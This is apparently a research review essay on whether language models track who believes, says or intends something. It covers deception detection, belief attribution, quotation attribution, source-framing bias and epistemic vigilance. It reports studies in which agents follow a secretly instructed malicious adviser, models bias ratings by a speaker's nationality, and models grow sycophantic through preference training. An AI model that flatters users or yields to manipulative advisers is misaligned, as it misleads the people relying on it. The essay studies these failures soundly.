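### Is training for helpfulness to blame?

The study can't show that alignment training caused any of this, because it didn't compare the chat models with their own base versions. Velutharambath and colleagues describe their Llama-3.1-8B as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base version. If they did run the base version, it had as strong a truth bias as the tuned models, which would be evidence against tuning as the cause.

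The measurements by Kauf and colleagues don't support the proposal either, since tuning left the models' probabilities about as sensitive to plausibility as before, or slightly less so. But tuning also raised Mistral's accuracy on the question with two numbered sentences from 63% to 84%, so it may make a model's knowledge of plausibility easier to use in an answer. If so, the model might use that knowledge even when the question is about something else, and the proposal could still be right.

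Velutharambath and colleagues also tested the models on two older collections for comparison, and the results help to separate a reliance on facts from a general habit of answering "honest". In one collection, people described true or invented plans for the coming week. The truth bias was stronger there than on DEFABEL, even though a reader can't check such plans against general knowledge. With the simple prompt, Mistral identified 7% of the invented plans, and the other three models identified no more than 1% each. Fact-checking can't explain this, but plausibility in a broader sense might, because most weekly plans sound likely.

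In the other collection, people wrote single sentences on any topic, half of them lies. The models did much better on these lies, which are often false claims about the world. Mistral caught 63% of the lies and accepted 76% of the true sentences, while GPT-4o-mini caught 29% and accepted 98%. Models therefore seem to label statements "honest" by default and depart from this mainly when a claim looks false. This helps them catch lies that are factually false but leads them to mislabel honest mistakes as lies.

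### Can anyone read intent from these texts?

The texts in DEFABEL may contain no usable trace of the writer's belief, which is a serious objection to using them as evidence about chat models. Velutharambath and colleagues largely take this view themselves. They looked for dozens of features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns, simpler sentences and more negative emotion, and found that none had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections.

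Classifiers trained on DEFABEL also failed. The researchers trained four statistical classifiers on these features and fine-tuned RoBERTa, or a similar model for German, on the texts themselves. They tested the models on topics that hadn't appeared in training. On the English texts, all five had F-scores between 0.47 and 0.51. On an older collection of opinions about controversial issues, the same methods reached 0.71 to 0.77, so they can detect differences between honest and dishonest writing when a collection contains them. But those differences may be quirks of how people wrote for that collection.

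Such differences might be missing here for several reasons. Honest and dishonest writers were both trying to persuade, and as Velutharambath and colleagues point out, a liar and a debater may write in much the same way. Someone defending a claim about camels had little at stake, and the writers were following instructions, a bit like actors speaking untrue lines on stage. Some may also have used a chatbot. The researchers removed the texts they suspected but probably missed some.

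The texts do contain some clues to deception, however. The researchers also ran the simple prompt on the 828 texts from the first German collection that they had set aside for training classifiers. GPT-4o-mini called 27% of the deceptive texts deceptive, but only 11% of the honest ones. With so many texts, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the texts it called deceptive, 81% were, compared with 64% of all the texts.

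This still doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini detected intent. Everyone in that collection argued for the same version of each statement, and some versions are much harder to believe than others. For example, few people believe that monkeys can add as well as humans, so most of those who argued for it were probably labelled deceptive. A model could beat the base rate just by flagging the least believable claims, without detecting anything about the individual writers.

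That would be a sensible strategy for a reader with no other evidence, as long as the reader considered how many people believe a claim rather than whether it is true. Many people wrongly believe that camels store water in their humps, so a sincere argument for that claim is unsurprising. The prompt also required a yes-or-no answer, so a model couldn't respond that the writer's belief was unclear.

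The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence that models neglect intent, because even an excellent reader might do no better on these texts. The explanations are better evidence, at least for Mistral, because they repeatedly treat factual error as a sign of dishonesty even though the prompt warned against this. They don't show how often plausibility decided the verdict, or whether newer and much larger models make the same mistake.

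### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would ask the same model two questions about each text, whether the claim is true and whether the author believes it. All four combinations of true or false and believed or disbelieved should be equally common for every topic. If H is the share of texts that the model calls honest, two differences then show what its verdicts depend on:

- effect of belief = H(believed) − H(disbelieved), comparing claims that are equally true;
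- effect of truth = H(true) − H(false), comparing writers with the same belief.

A model that judged honesty only by whether the speaker believed the statement would have a belief effect of 1 and a truth effect of 0, while one that judged only by whether the statement was true would have the reverse. A model that called everything honest would score 0 on both, as Mistral did on the four camel texts.

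The texts would also need to contain evidence of what the writer believes. Otherwise the test compares an answerable question with an unanswerable one. Researchers could add a private message in which the writer reveals a belief, or use texts on which human readers do clearly better than chance. The invented stories about Amy the opera singer contained such evidence, and models' ratings of intent did change with the speaker's situation while the remark stayed the same. To test the effect of training, researchers could compare the probabilities that base and tuned versions of a model give to the possible answers, so that a base model doesn't fail just because it ignores the format.

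An earlier study of the first German collection partly addresses this question. In *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) asked Mixtral 8x7B whether the writers were being deceptive. On unseen topics it was right 51% of the time, the same as random guessing. Mistral-7B, a smaller model from the same developer, judged whether each argument supported its claim and chose the right one of three answers 76% of the time.

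That gap overstates how much harder it is to judge intent. The two tasks used different models, and every argument was designed to support its claim, so always answering "supports" would have been right every time. Judging support also differs from judging plausibility, because a good argument can support a false claim. Still, Mistral-7B was right equally often for true and false claims (76%), and almost equally often for honest and deceptive authors (77% and 75%). This suggests that, at least on this question, it could judge support without relying on whether the claim was true.

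In some runs, Mixtral also had to judge whether the arguments were factual. These runs come closest to asking both questions about the same text, but the published scores cover only deception. Adding the factual question to a conversational prompt raised the share of honest texts that Mixtral correctly identified from 61% to 88%, but lowered the share of deceptive texts it identified from 34% to 11%. Because asking about facts changed Mixtral's judgements of honesty, a fair comparison should put the two questions in separate conversations.

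## Do models keep track of who said, wrote or believes something?

The arguments about camels may have contained no evidence of what their writers believed. When someone states a belief outright, a reader only needs to keep track of whose belief it is. This should be easy, whether or not the belief is true.

### Beliefs that people state

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called KaBLE, which combines 1,000 statements, half true and half false, with 13 kinds of question. Some ask whether a statement is true, for instance after a speaker has introduced it with "I know that". Others ask what somebody believes, or involve nested knowledge, such as what James knows about what Mary knows.

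In one kind of question, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. If the user says they believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and asks "Do I believe that?", the right answer is yes. Models often answered no because the claim about knuckles is false.

The models acknowledged 80.7% of false beliefs attributed to someone else with a phrase like "Mary believes that", but only 54.4% of those introduced by "I believe that". The gap remained when Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for a journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They classed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all later models as newer.

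| Models | Acknowledged another person's false belief | Acknowledged the user's false belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 version | 80.7% | 54.4% |
| Journal version, older models | 79% | 52.5% |
| Journal version, newer models | 95% | 62.6% |

Newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on Mary's false beliefs than on her true ones, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The gap was much larger for the user's beliefs. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of the true ones and 64.4% of the false ones, while the figures for DeepSeek R1 were over 90% and 14.4%.

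These errors follow plausibility, as Velutharambath and colleagues' proposal predicts. But a model that could only judge plausibility would also have rejected Mary's false beliefs. Newer models can evidently keep a false belief separate from the facts, though they often fail to do so when the believer is the person they are talking to.

KaBLE names the believer and states the belief, which makes the third-person questions easy. In the classic false-belief story, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the reader has to work out what the character believes to predict where they will look for it. The models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) got these stories right, as did nearly all the people, but earlier work had found that small changes, such as making the object's container transparent, could make models answer incorrectly.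 *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that only 34% of 41 open-weight models were sensitive to what a character knew.

### How the wording changes the answer

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave KaBLE's first-person questions to ten open-weight models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 family. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. For each expression, they measured the gap in accuracy between true and false claims.

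The gap averaged 28 percentage points with "I believe", 50 with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but it reversed to −14 with "I seriously doubt". Someone who doubts a false claim is right to doubt it, and models were more willing to confirm the doubt in that case. They seem to have answered whether the user's attitude was correct instead of whether the user had it.

Users' stated confidence affected accuracy only when it was 100%. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models gave the right answer at least 73% of the time for both true and false claims. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points on false claims, depending on the model, but hardly changed on true claims.

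The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 samples of this reasoning by strategy. In 42.9% of them, the models mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, the models answered correctly in 25.1% of these samples, compared with 75.8% of the rest. Fact-checking might only have been more common on questions that were hard for other reasons, so the researchers also added instructions about fact-checking to the prompt. The table averages the ten models' results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

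| Added instruction | Accuracy, true claims | Accuracy, false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Check the facts | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| You may or may not check the facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Don't check the facts | 94.5% | 80.7% |

All three instructions also included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder can't explain most of the improvement, because the "may or may not" version contained it and raised accuracy on false claims by only 8.5 points. Fact-checking therefore seems to cause many of the errors.

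The size of the improvement is less certain, because the right answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options and got similar results, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". The instruction may have made models more agreeable as well as more attentive to the question. Asking "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would help separate these effects, but Nguyen and Salim leave that for future work.

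The averages also hide very large differences between models. These are the results for "I believe":

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

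The Qwen models are the newest of those tested, and two of them did worst, so the problem doesn't simply disappear as models improve. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any leading closed models, such as GPT or Claude.

They also examined attention, the mechanism inside the models that controls how much each earlier token influences the next one. All ten models put more attention on the false claim before answering wrongly, though in one the difference was negligible. Weakening this attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging the same claims false fell only from 83% to 80%. But none of the other nine models clearly improved, so attention to the claim is at best a partial explanation for the wrong answers.

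### Is it wrong to correct the user?

One could reply that the models are trying to help by inferring the user's intent. People hardly ever sincerely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a cooperative listener of the kind Grice described would probably take the user to be asking whether the belief is right. On this view, "no" is a clumsy way of saying "no, that's a myth". This would also explain why models do better with Mary, since she isn't in the conversation to be corrected.

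I think this reply explains part of the gap but not all of it.

The instruction clearly told models to check the facts before answering the question about the user's stated belief. A reader who kept the two questions apart could have checked the fact and still answered "yes". But accuracy on false claims fell to 37.2%, so models often gave the result of the fact-check instead of answering the question about the user's belief.

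A model can correct a belief while acknowledging that the user holds it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, wants systems to register the belief first and then, if appropriate, check it. This matters because a doctor may need to know that a patient holds a false belief in order to make a diagnosis, and a note-taking assistant that "corrects" what someone said produces a false record. Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a user's belief as fact. Du, Kümpel and colleagues study this risk in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* by varying how users phrase their beliefs.

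Training for helpfulness may well be why models tend to correct users. But Nguyen and Salim tested only instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results whether base models do the same.

### Who is speaking in a novel?

Attributing speech often requires working out who a pronoun refers to. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) gives an example in which one line of dialogue is followed by "Sarrasine cried" and the next by "she said". The first speaker is named, but the reader has to know who "she" is to identify the second. In a long conversation, the narrator may not indicate who is speaking at all.

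Michel and colleagues compared systems for matching quotations with their speakers, using more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. The systems included Llama-3-8B, a small model from a family of chat models, and ModernBERT, a much smaller model that they trained specifically for this task. Both had a list of the characters.

| How the narrator signals the speaker | Llama-3-8B | Trained ModernBERT |
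| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| By a pronoun or description | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Not at all | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| All quotations | 89.8% | 94.5% |

Both systems made most of their errors on quotations where the text contained the fewest clues to the speaker. Michel and colleagues also found that accuracy on the harder quotations correlated with how well a model's internal representations linked different mentions of the same character. Famous novels are likely to be in Llama-3's training data, but Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* that memorisation didn't explain the model's large lead over earlier systems.

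These results don't show whether plausibility also misleads models. When the narrator doesn't indicate who is speaking, what a line says is legitimate evidence of who said it, since a doctor is more likely than a patient to give a diagnosis. But a model that relied too heavily on content would misattribute a line that the narrator clearly assigns to one character but that sounds much more like another. Michel and colleagues didn't separate out such lines.

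### Saying a sentence without asserting it

People also repeat words they don't endorse. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The sentence is no longer odd if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

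The researchers wrote sentences of this kind about 200 everyday facts, such as whether a side gate is closed. They attributed the sentences to a speaker called Robin and asked 12 models whether what she said made sense. In one version, Robin made the statement sincerely. In another, a teacher had asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add her own comment.

Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 points when models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the share rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Zheng and colleagues also tried "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half wasn't on the worksheet. Here the classroom setting lowered the share by 4 points with reasoning and raised it by 10 without, so the models weren't just being lenient about anything said in a lesson. The plausibility of Robin's words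 can't account for the difference either, because they were the same whether she was asserting them or reading them.

It is less clear how the models reached these answers. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a rule described in their training data. To find out, Zheng and colleagues used the idea behind the rational speech act model, in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say. They asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations could have led her to say what she did.

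The two sets of answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but still disbelieves it, like a visitor who has seen the safety inspection of a glass skywalk and still expects to fall. Most models answered that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when given such a sentence, the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning switched on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had answered that Robin would never say the sentence, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

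That conclusion may slightly underrate how well the models interpret speakers. On the philosophical account that Zheng and colleagues use as their standard, the odd sentence can be appropriate in the skywalk case. The models were therefore right to accept it when interpreting Robin and wrong to rule it out when speaking for her. The mismatch is still evidence that they don't interpret her by imagining what they would have her say.

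The worksheet experiment also used harmless subjects, gates and skywalks. A historian who quotes a racist pamphlet, or a user who reports a threat to a moderator, repeats harmful words without asserting them. A model trained to avoid harmful content might react to the words alone and treat the person quoting them as their author. The experiment can't rule this out, but researchers could adapt its design to test it by keeping a harmful sentence fixed and varying whether the writer endorses it, quotes it or argues against it.

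### Who wrote it?

Models are poor at recalling who wrote a quotation. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models nearly 8,000 quotations and asked them to name each author, with no web search and little or no reasoning. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right only about 25% to 27% of the time.

Accuracy rose with the author's fame, which Berman and colleagues estimated from the number of Google results for their name. They matched Black and White authors, and men and women, on this measure, but all 11 models were still more accurate for White authors, particularly White men. The errors therefore depend on the author, but the experiment didn't vary how plausible the quotations were.

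Models also left authors out when they could have named them. GPT-5.1 didn't mention Alice Walker when asked to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, although it identified her correctly when asked directly. Models left authors out even when the prompt included the author's name. They had been told to answer in one sentence, which probably explains many of the omissions but not why they left out White authors less often.

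This mostly tests whether a model remembers published words. Recognising an unfamiliar writer by style is a different skill, and a model could be good at only one of them.

### The same text under another name

A claimed author can also change how models judge a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with different sources, including "a person", "a person from China" and another language model.

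When no source was named, average agreement was generally above 90%. Naming "a person from China" as the source lowered it in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.22 points in Grok 2 and 2.64 points in o3-mini.

Some individual ratings changed sharply with the stated source. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the source was "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system. These are selected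 examples, and the average effects were far smaller.

A model that judged only the content would have given identical texts identical ratings. The plausibility that matters here is how likely a particular kind of person is to hold the view. That likelihood is reasonable evidence about whether the label is correct, but not about whether the argument is good.

Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged the statement from the view they expected its source to hold. If so, this is almost the reverse of the mistake in KaBLE, where models that were asked about a person's belief answered with the facts.

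The researchers offer two possible causes. Models may have learned from their training text that people usually share their government's position, or later training may have rewarded them for echoing official positions on sensitive subjects. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes because the researchers didn't compare the models with their base versions.

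## Do models discount speakers who have a reason to mislead?

It is often sensible to trust a recommendation less when its author earns money from it. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for adjusting trust in a claim to the speaker's knowledge, motives and incentives. Trusting an argument less because its author is Chinese, however, is usually a mistake.

Vigilance is a useful test of whether models pay attention to speakers, because an experimenter can change the speaker's motive while keeping the statement the same. It also matters when a report is misleading in ways that fact-checking can't catch. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Nothing in the report is false, so a reader has to ask why the researcher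 chose to mention those patients.

### How far to discount paid advice

Suppose someone recommends a credit card. A vigilant listener considers whether the speaker knows about credit cards, cares about the listener, and gains anything from the recommendation. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a way to combine goodwill and gain. The speaker weighs both people's interests:

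combined reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). The speaker is more likely to recommend the card when the combined reward is higher. The listener then reasons backwards from the recommendation, as in the rational speech act model, which this model extends.

As a simplified example, suppose the card is equally likely to be good or bad. A good card is worth 1 to the listener and a bad one −1, a referral bonus is worth 1 to the speaker, and saying nothing is worth 0 to both. Let λ be 0.2 for a stranger and 0.8 for a close friend. The speaker recommends the card with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3 × combined reward)), where the 3 sets how consistently the speaker pursues the reward.

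| Speaker | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Chance that a recommended card is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger, no bonus | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Stranger, bonus | 95% | 86% | 53% |
| Close friend, no bonus | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| Close friend, bonus | 95% | 14% | 87% |

A stranger who gets a bonus for recommending a bad card has a combined reward of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 and would recommend it 86% of the time. Because the stranger would recommend almost any card, the recommendation is very weak evidence that the card is good. If good and bad cards are equally likely beforehand, it raises the probability of a good card only to 0.953 ÷ (0.953 + 0.858) ≈ 0.53. The bonus matters less with a friend, who would seldom recommend a bad card for money.

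People's judgements follow the same pattern. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), the same three researchers had 626 American adults rate recommendations from four kinds of speaker with four sizes of incentive. The average ratings correlated with the rational model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. However, a much cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their goodwill, predicted the ratings about as well.

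To test the rational model against the crude rule, the researchers changed the stories so that a reward for the speaker also benefited the listener. For example, the two now split the referral bonus equally. A new group of 555 people trusted recommendations more as the incentive grew. The rational model predicts this result and the crude rule does not, so vigilance is different from distrusting every speaker who is paid.

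### Strangers, doctors and estate agents

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the original stories, in which the speaker's gain doesn't help the listener. Besides the credit card, the stories featured a doctor prescribing a drug whose maker had paid the doctor up to $10,000, and an estate agent earning a commission of 1% to 20%. The speaker could be anyone from a stranger to the listener's partner or mother.

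Each language model rated the recommended option from 0 to 100 for all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each incentive was worth to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put these ratings into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option. A high correlation means that the language model's judgements are consistent with each other, even if it is wrong about, for example, how much neighbours care.

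| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Three small models had correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 with the rational model.

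These results are strong evidence that models don't judge only plausibility. The larger models' ratings of the same recommendation changed with the speaker and the payment, much as people's did.

The reasoning models' lower scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.79 when the prompt made it the listener, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be poorly prepared for work that exposes them to people with bad motives. But they limited these models to 750 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short, and ran each prompt only 10 times, compared with 40 or more for the other models.

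We also can't tell from the stories whether the models did more than subtract incentive from goodwill, because Wu and colleagues didn't include the versions with shared rewards. A guessing game provides some evidence that the models did more. The game comes from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, in which competition between human players encouraged dishonest advice and made players less responsive to each other's answers.

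In Wu and colleagues' version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a distorted image contained. They could then change their estimate after seeing a number from a player with a clearer image. The number was either that player's advice or the player's real answer, which the model had "spied" on. Both models moved their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also moved further towards the other player's number when the players shared a reward than when they competed.

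The prompt made this easier by stressing that advice did not have to be honest. Step-by-step reasoning also made both models move further towards the other player's number, whether it was advice or a spied answer, so reasoning didn't simply make them more cautious.

### Real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then tested three of the models on 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. They removed the brand names so that the models couldn't rely on information about a product from their training data. As before, the models rated the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the deal to the channel.

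The fit with the rational model almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives." The advertisement figures below are averages over four versions of the prompt.

| Language model | Stories | Advertisements | Advertisements, with the sentence about motives |
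| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The sentence improved the fit in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight. But even the highest correlation, 0.31, means the rational model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in product ratings. The effect also depended on the wording. GPT-4o's average correlation rose only to 0.06 when the prompt asked what the speaker was trying to achieve, and to 0.12 when it asked whether the recommendation might be biased.

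The drop between the stories and the advertisements probably exaggerates how much vigilance the models lost, for several reasons:

- In the stories, a model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, where only the speaker and the payment changed. This made it obvious what the researchers were interested in. Each advertisement had its own conversation.
- The stories stated the exact payment. For the advertisements, models had to guess what the deal was worth, and every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less.
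- The advertisements were for different products. A model that paid attention to what each product offered would fit the rational model less well, but might be making better judgements.

Wu and colleagues also report no human ratings of the advertisements, so it isn't clear that people would have done better.

Another possible cause is that irrelevant detail distracts models from the motive. The fit was generally better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. With one prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest and zero for the longest. This evidence is only suggestive, because six of the 24 published correlations are zero to 14 decimal places. Real ratings would almost never produce that, so the calculation may be wrong.

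*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same approach to language teaching. The models had to judge a tutor's advice from the tutor's incentives and commitment to the student's long-term learning. Chen and colleagues report that a prompt built around a formal model of teachers' motives raised the correlation with human judgements to 0.958. On real teaching material, the prompt kept correlations with their rational model at about 0.3.

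Chen and colleagues' results shouldn't count as independent support. Their paper describes new tasks and data, but its baseline correlations for all ten models in the tutoring task match Wu and colleagues' to three decimal places, as do its 16 baseline figures for GPT-4o and Claude on real material. New experiments would not reproduce so many figures exactly, so there is no reliable baseline for judging whether the new prompt helped.

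### Agents that follow bad advice

Rating a product is different from acting on advice. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents on three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download of a video game among real websites that included scams and viruses (4 tasks);
- choosing the best of several online listings for an item, one of which was a real scam (10 tasks);
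- choosing which of four proposed code changes would safely fix a security flaw (10 tasks).

A separate model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions to either help or mislead the agent. In one case involving a 1969 sports car, the helpful adviser warned that a listing was suspiciously cheap, while the malicious one praised the same listing as a bargain.

Agents solved 71% of the tasks with no adviser, 91% with a helpful one and 31% with a malicious one. On the listings, malicious advice reduced the success rate from 68% to 22%. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to 0% on the websites but only from 70% to 60% on the code, so an agent's resistance in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

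Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task and vigilance are largely separate. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, the correlation between success without advice and success with malicious advice was 0.28, which was not statistically significant. But 18 points are too few to show that the two are separate, since a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.7. The models also differed little in overall skill, with average scores without advice all between 67% and 74%. The safer conclusion is that being good at a task did not protect agents from bad advice.

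The agents could often tell that the advice was bad, but they often went along with the speaker anyway. This is almost the reverse of what Velutharambath and colleagues proposed. When Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a warning to the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed right. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate conversations. One query extracts the recommended action, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then combines the results and updates an estimate of how helpful the adviser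 is.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness gave the best protection, but mostly by reducing the adviser's influence. Both of its scores are close to the 71% that agents achieved alone. A vigilant agent would resist the malicious adviser and still benefit from the helpful one.

The experiment is also a limited test of whether models recognize motives. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser, not what the adviser stood to gain. They had to infer bad intent from the quality of the advice, whereas Wu and colleagues' stories described the payment.

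### Can't they do it, or don't they?

A model that overlooks a speaker's motive to mislead might be unable to identify it, or might identify it when asked but not use it otherwise. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the model about the motive directly, then checking whether the answer affects its other judgements.

The evidence suggests that the agents' main problem was failing to use what they could work out. They distinguished good advice from bad in their ratings, and a warning improved their choices on the websites and listings. On the code tasks, however, the warning raised success with a malicious adviser by less than one percentage point, although the models had given the malicious recommendations an average rating of −0.32.

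Models can make a similar mistake with statistics. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models estimate a figure, such as a customer retention rate, from a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed. In some versions, one source reported a margin of error dozens of times too small for its sample. When models reviewed the retention claim on its own, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time.

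In the chat, the models gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the dissenting source's figure), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones across three scenarios. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the narrow range was "suspicious" but still gave the source significant weight.

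Telling models exactly which statistical checks to make reduced Opus 4.5's trust scores to 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism because trust in valid evidence fell too. Their label is a little harsh, since Opus had barely distinguished the two before and now clearly did. But the instructions don't work reliably, because they made two of the six models trust the impossible statistics more. The experiment also tests only how models handle bad numbers, and a model could do that poorly while still taking a speaker's motives into account.

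The advertisement results are less clear. Adding the sentence about motives improved the fit, so part of the problem was that models didn't consider motives unprompted. But the fit was still poor, perhaps because the models lacked the ability, reasonably attended to other features of the product, or were judged by an unsuitable measure. A test could keep an advertisement's wording the same and add a line disclosing either a large payment or none. If this disclosure changed the product's ratings only when the prompt mentioned motives, the models would be able to account for motives but wouldn't do so unprompted. If the ratings didn't change even then, although the models could correctly say who was paying whom, the models would be failing to connect the motive to the claim.

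## Does sycophancy make models worse readers?

Models have to infer the intent of users as well as third parties such as advertisers and malicious advisers, and users often have an opinion before they ask. If someone pastes in a hotel review and adds "I'm sure this is fake", the model has to interpret both the reviewer and the user. A model is sycophantic if it shifts its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy.

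### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. When raters comparing two answers can't easily check the facts, they may slightly favour the one that agrees with them, and the model learns to agree more often.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. In the standard mathematics of preference training, the difference in reward between the two answers is

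r(A) − r(B) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

and ideal training multiplies the odds of the model giving A instead of B by

e^([r(A) − r(B)] ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. If two answers are otherwise equally good and raters choose the agreeable one 60% of the time, the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. In practice, training usually stops before the model shifts this far, and raters also reward accuracy, but even a mild preference for flattery among raters can make a model sycophantic.

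Later researchers usually cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) for this explanation. In one of its tests, a model answers trivia questions first without a comment from the user and then with one, such as "I think it's" followed by a wrong answer. The drop in accuracy measures the sycophancy.

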